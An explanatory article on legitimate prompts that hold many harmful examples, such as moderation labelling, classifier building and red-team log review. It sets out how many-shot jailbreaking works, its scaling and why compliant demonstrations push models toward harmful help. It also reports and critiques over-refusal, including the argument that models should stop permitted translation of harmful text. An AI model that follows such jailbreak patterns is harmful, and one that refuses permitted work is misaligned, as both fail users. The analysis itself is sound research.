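# Legitimate long-context work that contains many harmful examples

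## Why legitimate prompts can look like an attack

Some legitimate work with large language models fills the prompt with hateful, violent or dangerous writing. Content moderators use the models to sort posts by the rule they break, and engineers use them to build toxicity classifiers, which flag abusive text. Red-team analysts, who study attacks on AI systems, use them to read attack logs. Novelists use them on violent chapters, and extremism researchers use them on propaganda. Many-shot jailbreaking, an attack on a model's safety training that researchers at the AI developer Anthropic and their co-authors described in 2024, also fills the prompt with harmful text. A defence that reacts to the amount of such text can therefore catch legitimate work too.

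### Learning from examples in the prompt

Users can't change a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what it writes, but they can teach it a task by putting worked examples in the prompt. This is called in-context learning. Each example, called a demonstration or shot, usually consists of an input and the right output for it. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) write this as y = M(t, D, x), where the model M receives a task description t, a set of demonstrations D and a new input x, and returns an answer y. The formula doesn't limit what the demonstrations contain, so they can be film reviews or death threats.

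Prompts that look similar can differ greatly, as three imaginary examples with 200 items each show. In the *labelling prompt*, a moderator pastes 200 hateful posts, each followed by its policy label (such as "threat" or "intolerance"), and ends with an unlabelled post. In the *generation prompt*, a user pastes 200 hateful posts without labels and asks for twenty similar ones. In the *dialogue prompt*, which is a many-shot jailbreak, a user writes 200 exchanges in which somebody asks a harmful question and an AI assistant answers it in full, then adds a harmful question of their own.

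Most commercial models would decline to answer that last question if the user sent it alone, because developers train them to refuse requests for harmful help. This refusal training happens after the model has learned to predict text, when its developer trains it further on sample conversations and then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards some replies over others. Researchers sometimes also keep a "helpful-only" version, which has learned to follow instructions but has had no harmlessness training.

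### Many-shot jailbreaking

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (NeurIPS 2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used a helpful-only model to write hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers. They shuffled the pairs and formatted them as a conversation between a human and an assistant, though the target model had written none of the assistant's lines. They then put a target question at the end and sent the whole text as a single prompt.

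Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model. Five demonstrations had no effect, while 256 worked consistently. On requests about matters such as weapons and disinformation, the team tested prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the share of harmful replies was still rising at that length. On a test of malign personality traits, about 128 demonstrations were enough for all five models tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Variety also mattered, since demonstrations about discrimination alone did not get the model to help with deception, but demonstrations from every category except deception did.

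The effect grew in a regular way, which Anil and colleagues describe with this formula:

−E[log P(harmful response | n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply after n demonstrations, averaged over many target questions. A smaller value means a likelier reply. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls as n grows, and K is a floor that remains however many demonstrations the attacker adds. When K is zero, the curve is a power law, which appears as a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes.

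In an invented example using natural logarithms, C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. One demonstration gives a value of 8, or a probability of about 1 in 3,000, and the value halves each time n quadruples. The probability is just under 2% at four demonstrations, 37% at 64 and 61% at 256. A tester who tried no more than four demonstrations would probably conclude that the model was safe.

The most important finding for legitimate users is that in-context learning also follows power laws on harmless tasks. Anil and colleagues measured it on six datasets unrelated to jailbreaking, including trivia questions and common-sense reasoning. They took the result as some evidence that the attack and ordinary learning from examples rely on related mechanisms. They warned that if the same internal circuits underlie both, it may be hard to block the attack without damaging ordinary in-context learning.

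That "if" matters because two curves can have the same shape but different causes. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted several formulas to small models they had trained on artificial data. A formula from probability theory fitted about as well as the power law and was better at predicting results for long prompts from short ones. The pattern itself seems fairly solid, since *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same power law for the attack on a later model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the success rates from 2024 do not describe the models of 2026, because Anthropic warned other developers before it published and had already put some mitigations in place.

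### Five kinds of work

Labelling prompts are used in content moderation. Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for software developers, describes a prompt that contains a list of forbidden categories, preferably with definitions, and either one message or a numbered batch. The model returns a short machine-readable record with each offending message's number, its categories and a brief explanation. The guide's cost estimate assumes 100 characters per post and 3.5 characters per token. At that rate, 200 posts come to roughly 5,700 tokens, a small fraction of what current models accept.

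Moderation rules can be longer than the posts being judged. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) uses "policy-as-prompt" to mean giving a model such rules as an instruction. This lets a platform change its moderation by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. Some platforms will want to add past decisions to the rules, and the prompt will then contain harmful posts both as examples and as material to judge. *Case as Judge* (2026) mentions a system that keeps a library of safe and unsafe examples for this purpose, so that its operators can correct its behaviour quickly.

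Builders of toxicity classifiers need the same labels, but as training data for another program. They also need the posts themselves, which are scarce. When Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 posts at random from Bluesky, human reviewers judged 2.7% of them unsafe. Veiled abuse is even harder to collect because keyword searches can't find it. *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference* (Wang and Chang, 2022) notes that researchers were already prompting language models to produce hate-speech datasets. These prompts have a legitimate purpose, but they ask for new hateful text, perhaps thousands of items, which the builder uses to train a classifier to detect real hate speech.

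Wang and Chang also used this kind of instruction to classify existing posts. They gave the language model GPT-2 one instruction to write something toxic and another to write something free of toxicity, then calculated how probable a post was under each. If the post was more probable under the toxic instruction, they classed it as toxic. The model never had to write any abuse, but anyone who saw the toxic instruction without the surrounding program would take it for a request for slurs. Adding a few unlabelled posts from the same source as examples improved the results on all three of their datasets, though the method remained only a little better than chance.

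Red-team analysis is legitimate work that can require a prompt containing the attack dialogue itself. The analyst has logs of attacks on a model, with the harmful questions and the model's replies, including replies it should not have given. The task is to judge whether the model complied in each exchange and how bad the reply was, or to describe the attacker's technique. Anil and colleagues needed such judgments for their own study and used a classifier to distinguish refusals from compliant replies. Sorting many-shot attacks is an extreme case, since a single attack can run to nearly 70,000 tokens. The analyst's prompt then contains the attacker's entire prompt, plus an instruction to examine it.

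Fiction has no pairs of input and output. When a novelist pastes in a manuscript, the harmful passages are scattered through it, such as a killer's monologue, a racist's dinner-table talk or a torture scene. The manuscript's length is no longer much of an obstacle. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the research for general readers, the amount of text a model could take in grew from about 4,000 tokens (a long essay) at the start of 2023 to a million or more (several long novels) in some models. The writer may want only a list of continuity errors, but often wants the next scene in the same voice, in which case the output is meant to resemble the harmful passages.

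Researchers of extremism give a model forum threads, pamphlets and speeches, usually with a codebook, the list of categories and definitions that human coders in the social sciences work from. They want a code for each item, or a summary of how an argument runs through the collection. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of prompting for such tasks and found that codebook prompts generally gave the highest accuracy. Fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled data, still beat every kind of prompt, but it requires enough labelled data and some engineering, which a historian with a folder of pamphlets may not have.

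### Why people supply hundreds of examples

Part of the reason for a moderator to add hundreds of examples to the rules, rather than three, comes from measurements on ordinary classification. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested 12 models on 21 tasks. For each task, they started with a short prompt of about 1,000 tokens and added demonstrations until it reached 128,000. They used up to 200 test items per task and repeated each run with three random seeds. They gave the models almost no instructions, so nearly all the information about the task came from the demonstrations.

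Classification improved steadily with more examples. Summarisation gained more slowly, while translation and many reasoning tasks gained little or nothing. From these results the team assembled a benchmark, ManyICLBench. One half of it consists of five tasks in which models lean on the demonstrations most similar to the new item. Four of those are classification tasks, such as recognising what a bank's customer is asking for, and the fifth is a puzzle about geometric shapes. The average scores on these five tasks, out of 100, were:

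| Model | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-Large | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 31.6 | 63.6 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.4 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 72.4 |

Most of the gain came by 16,000 tokens, and some models got markedly worse at the longest prompt lengths. A demonstration in the banking task takes about 13 tokens, so 200 need about 2,600 tokens, and the longest prompt could hold more than 5,000 demonstrations. At 2,600 tokens, the models were still improving quickly. Qwen2-72B's average score, for example, rose from 42 to 54 between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens.

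Zou and colleagues also tested why the extra examples helped. On two of the classification tasks, they gave two models only the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the item being classified, and the models did almost as well as with the full set. When they removed that 10% instead, performance dropped sharply. Long lists of demonstrations seem to help partly because they let the model find the closest case. A moderator who can't predict tomorrow's posts and has no software to pick out similar examples therefore has a good reason to include them all.

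None of these datasets contains hate speech, and the gains probably overstate how much the method would help with moderation. One task has 150 categories, but a 1,000-token prompt fits only about 110 of its demonstrations, so the shortest prompts could not show every category. A prompt of that length could show every label in a ten-label moderation policy.

Results on harmful text itself are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues gave models up to 128 demonstrations of how to classify English comments as toxic or benign. Llama-3.1-8B did best with all 128, reaching an F1 score of 0.971. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that were harmful with the share of harmful items that the model flagged; 1 is perfect.) BERT, an older kind of language model that they had trained on 4,000 labelled comments, scored about the same, at 0.969. But when the researchers chose demonstrations at random, Qwen2-7B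 and Mistral-7B did best with eight. When the task was to detect toxicity, spam and negative sentiment at once, Llama did best with 192 demonstrations, scoring 0.918, and adding written definitions of the categories raised that to 0.934.

Other results are less encouraging still. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) tested four models with at most six demonstrations. Only GPT-4o got better at detecting toxicity, though all four got better at naming the targeted group. *SMARTER* (2025) gave commercial models 16 demonstrations for each category of hate speech, and on a set with six categories GPT-5-chat scored between 0.29 and 0.51, depending on the random seed. Examples can also cost more than written rules without working better. Majumdar and colleagues put ten moderated posts per label and ten safe posts into each prompt, about a hundred in all. Their best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1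 of 0.59 on random Bluesky posts, compared with 0.60 when given the written policy and no examples. The examples roughly tripled the bill for the commercial models.

Hundreds of harmful demonstrations are therefore justified for some models and some sets of labels, though a user can only find out which by trying. But a moderator judging a batch of 200 harmful posts has all 200 in the prompt, whether or not any of them serves as an example.

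### The three prompts side by side

A program that counted harmful items would find 200 in each of the three prompts. The differences lie elsewhere.

| | Labelling prompt | Generation prompt | Dialogue prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks in the 200 items | Strangers, whom the user quotes | Strangers, whom the user quotes | A questioner and an invented assistant in the model's own role |
| What mapping the items show | From a hateful post to a policy label | None; the posts only share a manner | From a harmful question to a compliant answer |
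| What comes out | A label | New hateful posts | An answer to a harmful question |

The middle row matters most for in-context learning. A model that learns the pattern in the labelling prompt perfectly gets better at labelling. The harmful text is all in the input, and each example strengthens a pattern of responding with a label such as "threat", whereas each example in the dialogue prompt strengthens a pattern of responding with harmful help. Experiments are needed to show whether real models separate the two so cleanly, but the power law doesn't imply that many labelled posts must push a model towards writing hateful ones.

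An honest labelling prompt and a working jailbreak can have nearly the same layout. Zhang and colleagues arranged their toxicity prompts as a long series of entries, each with a line marked "Query" and a line marked "Answer". To test whether their jailbreak depended on its chat format, Anil and colleagues replaced the speakers' names with "Question" and "Answer", and it still worked. Telling the two kinds of prompt apart therefore requires reading what follows the word "Answer". This matters for defences because Anthropic had more success with inspecting and altering prompts before the model reads them than with further training.

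Philosophers distinguish between *using* words, which means asserting them as one's own, and *mentioning* them, which means quoting or discussing them. "Paris is crowded" uses the city's name, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions it. A moderator who pastes in a threat and asks which rule it breaks is mentioning the threat, not making it. The 200 posts in the labelling prompt are all mentions, and so are the racist opinions a character voices at the dinner table in the manuscript. People usually recognize this difference easily, but language models sometimes miss it.

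The distinction does not settle every case, because a weapon recipe is just as usable when quoted, even though a quoted threat no longer threatens anyone. A red-team analyst's logs may contain such recipes, so the better protection there is to limit the output to a verdict of "complied" or "refused", which repeats none of the instructions. The generation prompt is harder because, although its 200 posts are mentions, the twenty new ones will be complete pieces of abuse that anyone could copy and send. A harasser could submit the same prompt as someone building a classifier, and the two would differ only in how they used the reply.

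## What published rules permit, and when a refusal counts as wrong

A refusal is wrong only if the applicable rules permit the request. Those rules come from the company that trained the model and from any business that has built a product on it. A homework helper that won't sort hate speech may be following its operator's instructions, while the same refusal from a general-purpose assistant may go against its developer's published policy. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published an explicit rule on harmful text supplied by users.

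### OpenAI's rule on supplied text

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025 edition tells them to comply with "limited requests to transform or analyze" text the user has pasted in, even if the output would normally break the rules on harmful content. The tasks it lists are translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar.

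OpenAI argues that a user who already has a text gains little when a model transforms it, and that many simpler tools can translate or reformat text. It also points to legitimate uses, including content moderation and annotation. A prompt asking a model to label 200 hateful posts is therefore close to a central example of what the rule protects.

The output may contain only material from the user's text. The model should not fill gaps in that text, add harmful material, correct instructions for a harmful act, or fetch a document from a link or title. OpenAI doesn't define "limited", which could refer to the kind of change or to the amount of text. Both examples under the rule are small. In one, the user wants a question about buying cannabis translated into German, and in the other, the user wants an alumni directory converted to a spreadsheet.

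OpenAI has since revised the document, so the 2025 wording may no longer be current. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 that mainly concerned teenagers. They mention no change to the rule on transforming text, though both updates included unspecified small edits. A larger revision on October 29, 2026 reorganised the document around five values and adjusted some default behaviour, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements.

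### Three tiers of content

The rule depends on a division of harmful content into three tiers:

| Tier | Main contents | Writing it from scratch | Transforming the user's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never | Never |
| Restricted | Dangerous instructions, such as weapon recipes; sensitive personal data | No, whatever the purpose | Yes, within the limits above |
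| Sensitive | Erotica and gore; OpenAI puts its rules on hateful and extremist content in the same part | Only in suitable contexts, which differ by rule | Yes, within the limits above |

The tiers predate the October 2025 edition. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises an earlier version that already allowed transformations of restricted content but not of prohibited content. The first edition, from May 2024, had a cruder test for some of this material. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes its rule against anything unsuitable for "a conversation in a professional setting", which could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. By October 2025, slurs came under a separate rule on hateful content, which covers text that attacks a protected group and allows for analysis and education.

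The prohibited tier limits how the model can help moderators who handle child abuse. The model may discuss the subject in non-graphic, educational terms, but it may not translate or summarise a sexual text about a minor for anyone. It is less clear whether the model may label such a text. OpenAI counts classifying as a kind of transformation, but it forbids producing the content, and the label "child safety" reproduces none of it, so the more natural reading is that the label is allowed. Releasebot records a separate OpenAI classifier for images, open only to approved organisations, which scores pictures to help trained reviewers decide what to look at first.

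### Where the five kinds of work fall

Extremism researchers are in much the same position as moderators, since coding pamphlets is classification and condensing a forum thread is summarising. People who build toxicity classifiers are worse off if they need new examples. OpenAI states that there is no "good cause" exception, and that a model should not supply new disallowed material even for research that seems legitimate. Under this rule, a model is right to refuse the generation prompt even if the person asking is honest, so it doesn't have to tell a classifier builder from a harasser.

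In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a sample of propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer quotes one line, identifies it as propaganda and explains the harm, while an answer that gives the line without critical framing counts as a violation. This exception is of little use to the builder, who needs posts without that framing.

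A novelist who asks for a list of continuity errors is asking for analysis of supplied text. A request for the next chapter is a request for new writing, which other rules govern. The rule on gore has an exception for artistic contexts, which would cover a torture scene. The rule on hateful content mentions critical, analytical and educational contexts but not fiction, so careful readers could disagree about whether a model should write a racist character's dinner-table speech.

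A red-team analyst who wants only verdicts on a log is asking for classification, which the transformation rule permits. It is less clear whether translating a log that contains a weapon recipe is allowed, because the rule suspends the ban on dangerous instructions but leaves other rules in force, including one that forbids help with illicit activity.

OpenAI also ranks the parts of a prompt by authority, which matters for the dialogue prompt built as a many-shot jailbreak. Quoted text and the assistant's earlier messages have no authority to instruct the model. In one example, a developer asks whether a comment is spam, and the comment contains a line telling language models that it isn't. The model should still answer "yes". If a user pastes in a long text without quotation marks, the model should work out where it begins and ends and treat it as quoted. Under these rules, 200 invented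 answers don't give the model permission to write another, but in-context learning can still lead it to do so.

Partial refusals can also break the rules. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI marks the reply as a violation because the assistant first raises ethical questions that the user has to address. A moderator could make a similar complaint if the assistant labeled the content but added a lecture.

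OpenAI reserves the right to block requests or monitor accounts at the system level, and the Spec does not cover these measures. A guard classifier can therefore stop a request that the model should fulfil under its own rules. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models adhere to such specifications, describes the remaining gaps across developers as significant.

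### Anthropic's weighing of context

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. Its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude usually can't verify who is writing. It therefore suggests that Claude imagine the whole range of people who might plausibly send the same message, then choose the response that would work best across all of them. Claude should consider how severe the possible harm is and how much the answer adds to what is freely available. It should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million means harm, and grant some low-risk requests even if most senders have bad motives.

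The constitution compares an operator, meaning a business that builds on Claude, to a relatively trusted employer. An operator's instructions can loosen or tighten Claude's defaults within Anthropic's limits. If those instructions describe a moderation service, someone who pastes in 200 threats is probably a moderator, which gives Claude more reason to help. For fiction, Claude has to weigh the value of creative work against the chance that the story is a cover for extracting dangerous information. Anthropic lists refusing to engage with fiction among the signs of excessive caution, along with moralising and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. A few prohibitions hold in every context, including one on generating child sexual abuse material.

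Weighing considerations lets Claude consider factors that OpenAI's rule leaves out, such as who the operator is. But it also makes a false refusal harder to prove, because the person complaining has to show that Claude weighed those factors badly.

Anthropic's moderation guide also warns that, regardless of the prompt, Claude may flag material that Anthropic considers particularly dangerous. The guide gives the example of an adult website that tells Claude it permits explicit posts but finds that Claude still flags them. It advises developers to read Anthropic's usage policy before they build a moderation system. When Claude flags permitted posts, it returns labels in the right format, but they are wrong under the customer's policy. These errors are probably easier to miss than refusals because the software that receives the labels will accept them.

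### The argument for stopping

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view to OpenAI in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They argue that a model should consider the supplied text as well as the task, and should stop a harmless task when the text is harmful. They compare the model to a professional translator, citing the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters. By their account, the code requires members to refuse texts that could harm the public interest, such as material on weapon production. They also cite the conviction of a man named Mehanna for providing material support to Al Qaeda, support that included translating radical books and videos into English.

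To get harmful texts for testing how models behave, the team had an uncensored model write harmful questions in ten categories, including hate, self-harm and graphic violence, and kept 50 questions per category. The same model then wrote five answers to each. OpenAI's Moderation API, a guard classifier, flagged 1,357 of these 2,500 answers as harmful, and the team used those as test material. They averaged about 311 tokens. Human annotators checked a sample of 400 and agreed that all were harmful.

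The researchers combined each text with nine tasks and gave every combination to nine models, which produced 12,213 responses per model. They used the Moderation API again, this time to judge the responses. Its accuracy was roughly 80% on a sample of 600 responses that humans had also labelled.

Translation had the highest rate of harmful responses, averaging 0.512 across the nine models. The table below shows each task's rate and what OpenAI's transformation rule implies for that task. The last column is an inference from the rule's wording, because Chu and colleagues did not score their tasks this way.

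| Task | Share of responses judged harmful | Under OpenAI's transformation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.512 | Permitted |
| Summarising | 0.400 | Permitted |
| Explaining the text | 0.352 | Permitted if it adds nothing harmful |
| Story writing | 0.325 | Not covered: new writing |
| Polishing | 0.319 | Permitted for language, not for dangerous details |
| Extending the text | 0.268 | Not covered: new writing |
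| Dissemination | 0.145 | Not covered: new writing |
| Writing in the same style | 0.095 | Not covered: new writing |
| Writing on the same topic | 0.071 | Not covered: new writing |

On average, a harmful text drew harmful responses from Qwen3 on 3.9 of the nine tasks and from Llama 3 on 0.18. When the task was to explain the text, the rates were 0.772 for Qwen3 and 0.005 for Llama 3. Newer models were not consistently more cautious, since GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 tasks and the older GPT-4 Turbo averaged 1.9. Results also varied by subject, with graphic violence leading to harmful responses on an average of 4.8 tasks and hate on 0.9.

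Chu and colleagues also tried telling models to check the input for safety before starting. They had models translate 94 texts from the hate category with this instruction, with no such instruction, or with an instruction to skip the check, and human annotators judged the results. Asking for the check substantially reduced harmful responses.

### One reply, two scores

Suppose a user pastes in a hateful paragraph and asks for a Chinese translation, and the model translates it faithfully. Chu and colleagues count the translation as a harmful response and therefore an alignment failure, but under OpenAI's transformation rule it is the correct response. A refusal would count as a success under Chu and colleagues' scoring and as a false refusal under OpenAI's rule. The safety-check instruction therefore improves results on Chu and colleagues' measure but causes errors under OpenAI's rule when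 the translation is permitted. Llama 3 is the safest of the nine models by the first standard, but by the second it may be one of the least useful for this work.

The two positions overlap more than this suggests. Five of the nine tasks call for new writing, which the transformation rule doesn't protect, so OpenAI would also object to many of the harmful responses in those tasks. The dispute is mainly about translating, summarising, polishing and explaining, which are also the tasks that extremism researchers and editors need.

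Subtracting 0.512 from 1 does not give the false-refusal rate for translation, because a response that the Moderation API passed may have been a refusal, a softened translation, or a faithful translation that the API failed to catch. OpenAI's Spec also does not bind the makers of Llama, Qwen or Gemini. Of the three OpenAI models in the study, only GPT-5.2, in a version dated December 2025, is recent enough for the Spec's October 2025 edition to have been the current policy.

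Among versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, those that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of model quality, gave more harmful responses. Chu and colleagues see this as a possible trade-off between safety and usefulness. But if a faithful translation is scored as harmful, a more capable model will score worse partly because it translates better.

### What a translation or summary adds

OpenAI's claim that a transformation adds little is most convincing when the user can already read and use the text. A moderator who asks for a summary of fifty English posts saves an hour but learns nothing she couldn't have learned by reading them. The claim is weaker for translation, because someone who has a bomb manual in a language they can't read doesn't have usable instructions until it is translated. Chu and colleagues also point out that a text on ways to bully people, once translated into French,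 can do harm among French speakers. A summary can add something too, if it picks out the six steps that matter from a rambling manual.

OpenAI answers that other tools will do the same job. That seems right for ordinary prose, since translation software is free and translating a hateful post takes no special skill. Refusing would hurt the moderator more than the harasser, who can use another tool and doesn't need an accurate translation. OpenAI's answer is less reassuring for long technical documents, which a strong language model may translate noticeably better than the alternatives.

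The comparison with human translators is also weaker than it appears. A translator can ask a client what the work is for and judge the reply, but a model usually has to take a stated purpose on trust. Courts need exact translations of threats, and police need to know what propaganda says. Mehanna was convicted of supporting Al Qaeda, and a police translator could lawfully have translated the same books into English. The case therefore suggests that purpose matters, but neither side's rule considers it. Chu and colleagues would have the model stop because of the content alone, and OpenAI would have it continue because the user already has the content.

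The severity of the material seems a better place to draw the line. Translated instructions for a weapon could give a reader a great deal that is new to them, while translated insults give very little. The average of 0.512 covers both kinds of text, so it doesn't measure how often models translated the dangerous kind. A more useful measurement would separate instructions from abuse and threats, and count refusals directly.

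### When the output is a label

Most of this dispute does not apply when the output is a label. Writing "threat" beside item 47 does not translate any of the threat's content or convey it to another audience. None of the nine tasks in Chu and colleagues' study was classification, and they define the risk as a model carrying on and generating harmful responses. A bare label is not a harmful response, so their results are not evidence against labelling.

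They also say, more broadly, that a morally conscious person who comes across harmful material should stop at once and report it. That principle would still cause trouble if a developer applied it to every task. A moderation tool, for example, would stop at the very posts it is meant to sort. A safety check before the task makes little sense here either, because deciding whether a post is harmful is most of the job.

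Some labelling requests carry risk. Anthropic's moderation guide asks for brief explanations, which can repeat the words they describe. Repeating a slur hardly matters, because the moderator already has the post on screen, but explaining why a recipe is dangerous could reveal which step makes it work. What the user asks the model to judge matters even more. If a user pasted in fifty bomb recipes and asked only for "works" or "doesn't work" beside each one, the output would contain no instructions but would tell a bomb-maker which recipe to follow.

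## Theory: what a model can infer from a run of harmful examples

Published rules set out how a model should handle harmful text, but its behavior depends partly on the task it infers from the prompt. An influential theory treats in-context learning as this kind of inference. It implies that the hateful or dangerous text in a run of harmful examples reveals little about the task, and that the labels or answers beside it reveal much more.

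### Inferring a hidden task

The theory comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's example, a prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, gives "Polish" the highest probability, although "a physicist" would be just as true. Nothing in the prompt names the task, so the model must have inferred it from the examples.

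Xie and colleagues trace a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt to its training on ordinary text. A biography stays a biography from one sentence to the next, so a model that predicts text well has to work out what kind of document it is in. It can apply the same skill to a list of examples. They trained small models on artificial documents, each of which followed a hidden pattern. The models could learn from examples in a prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden patterns in their training text.

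For a list of separate tasks, the theory comes down to this formula:

p(y | x, D) = Σ_t p(y | x, t) · p(t | D)

Here x is the new input, y is a possible output, D is the set of demonstrations, and t is a candidate task, such as "give the nationality". The term p(t | D) is the probability of that task given the demonstrations, p(y | x, t) is the probability of the output under that task, and Σ_t sums their products over all candidate tasks. If the nationality task has a probability of 0.95 and would produce "Polish" with a probability of 0.9, it contributes 0.855 to the probability of "Polish".

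Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, supplies the second term:

p(t | D) ∝ p(t) · p(D | t)

The prior, p(t), is the probability of task t before any demonstrations, and p(D | t) is the probability of the demonstrations D if t is the task. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each product p(t)p(D | t) by the sum of the products for all tasks makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a comparison of two tasks, anything equally probable under both cancels out.

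### The three prompts in numbers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the labelling prompt has only two possible tasks, labelling posts and producing more hateful text, with prior probabilities of 20% and 80%. Each hateful post is equally probable under both tasks, so only the labels change the odds. A policy label such as "threat" has a probability of 0.9 after a post if the task is labelling, and 0.01 if it is producing hateful text. Each demonstration therefore multiplies the odds in favour of labelling by 90, and the first one raises the probability of labelling from 20% to 96%.

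In the dialogue prompt, the candidates are an assistant that refuses harmful requests and an assistant that answers everything. The second has a prior probability of 0.1%. The harmful questions don't change the odds, because people could ask either assistant the same questions. If each compliant answer is twice as probable from the assistant that answers everything, the odds in favor of that assistant double with every exchange and are about even after ten.

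The 200 posts in the generation prompt have no labels or answers. Suppose the possible tasks are to write new posts (40% probable), label the existing ones (30%) or summarise them (30%). If the posts are equally probable under all three tasks, seeing them doesn't change these probabilities.

| Prompt | Task | Prior | After 2 items | After 10 items | After 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Labelling posts | 20% | 99.95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
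| Dialogue | Answering everything | 0.1% | 0.4% | 51% | Nearly 100% |
| Generation, without its instruction | Writing new posts | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

An instruction can show which task the user wants when the examples alone can't. If "write twenty similar ones" is 100 times more probable when the user wants new posts than when the user wants anything else, the probability of the writing task rises to 98.5%. With the same 200 posts but an equally clear instruction to "label each post", the probability of the labelling task reaches 97.7%. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) states the underlying condition that demonstrations can identify a task only if they would look different under other possible tasks. Where they would look the same, adding more of them doesn't help.

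The labels in two demonstrations are enough to show that the task is to label posts. The labels in the other 198 help to show which policy the moderator uses, since two platforms may agree on most posts but differ on veiled threats.

### How quickly real models switch

Real models need more examples than these numbers suggest. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for this by giving each further demonstration less weight:

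log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of demonstrations, b is the starting log-odds of the behaviour, γ is the strength of the evidence and α sets how much the demonstrations are discounted. With α at 0.5, 100 demonstrations count as only ten, so the behaviour in the dialogue example reaches even odds after 100 exchanges instead of ten. Behaviour barely changes at first and then changes quickly, as it did in Anil and colleagues' attacks.

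Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personality traits, including psychopathy and narcissism, by asking models whether they would say a given statement. Its predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B. The fit is close, but it is to averages over many prompts that asked yes-or-no questions, and the other two models they tested were of similar size. A single long conversation with a much larger model may not follow the same curve.

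In the formula, safety training lowers the prior. When Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training, the trained version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough demonstrations still made it behave unsafely. In the invented dialogue example, cutting the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million only raises the number of exchanges needed for even odds from ten to 20. This explains why developers look for defences that act on the demonstrations.

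### What an instruction is worth

A moderator's prompt usually has both a written instruction and examples. Tong and colleagues multiply their contributions:

p(i, D | t) = p(i | t) · Π_n p(x_n, y_n | t)

The instruction i contributes one factor, each pair of input x_n and output y_n contributes another, and Π_n multiplies the pairs' factors together. Copying the instruction beside every example adds no evidence, because the copies aren't independent. A long enough run of examples can therefore outweigh an instruction. In the invented example, if a warning to refuse dangerous requests appears above the attacker's prompt and favours the refusing assistant by 100 to 1, about seven more exchanges cancel it. By the same reasoning, a heading such as "for content moderation" can't make 200 compliant answers look like a labelling task.

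*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) calculates how many demonstrations a description can replace in a numerical task where the learner must discover five hidden weights. To an ideal learner that has seen no demonstrations, a very precise description that always fits the task is worth about 106 of them. If one description in ten belongs to another task, the same description is worth only 4.7. Its value rises to 83.5 after the learner has seen 100 demonstrations, because they provide evidence about whether the description applies.

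They also tested language models, with prompts that stated how precise and how reliable the description was. Without step-by-step reasoning, all the models used a highly specific description far less than an ideal learner would. Most came close to the ideal when they could reason first. The figures come from arithmetic and can't be converted into numbers of hateful posts. Still, the results give moderators a reason to keep their examples even when the written policy is detailed, particularly if they use a model without reasoning to save money.

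### Limits and the main objection

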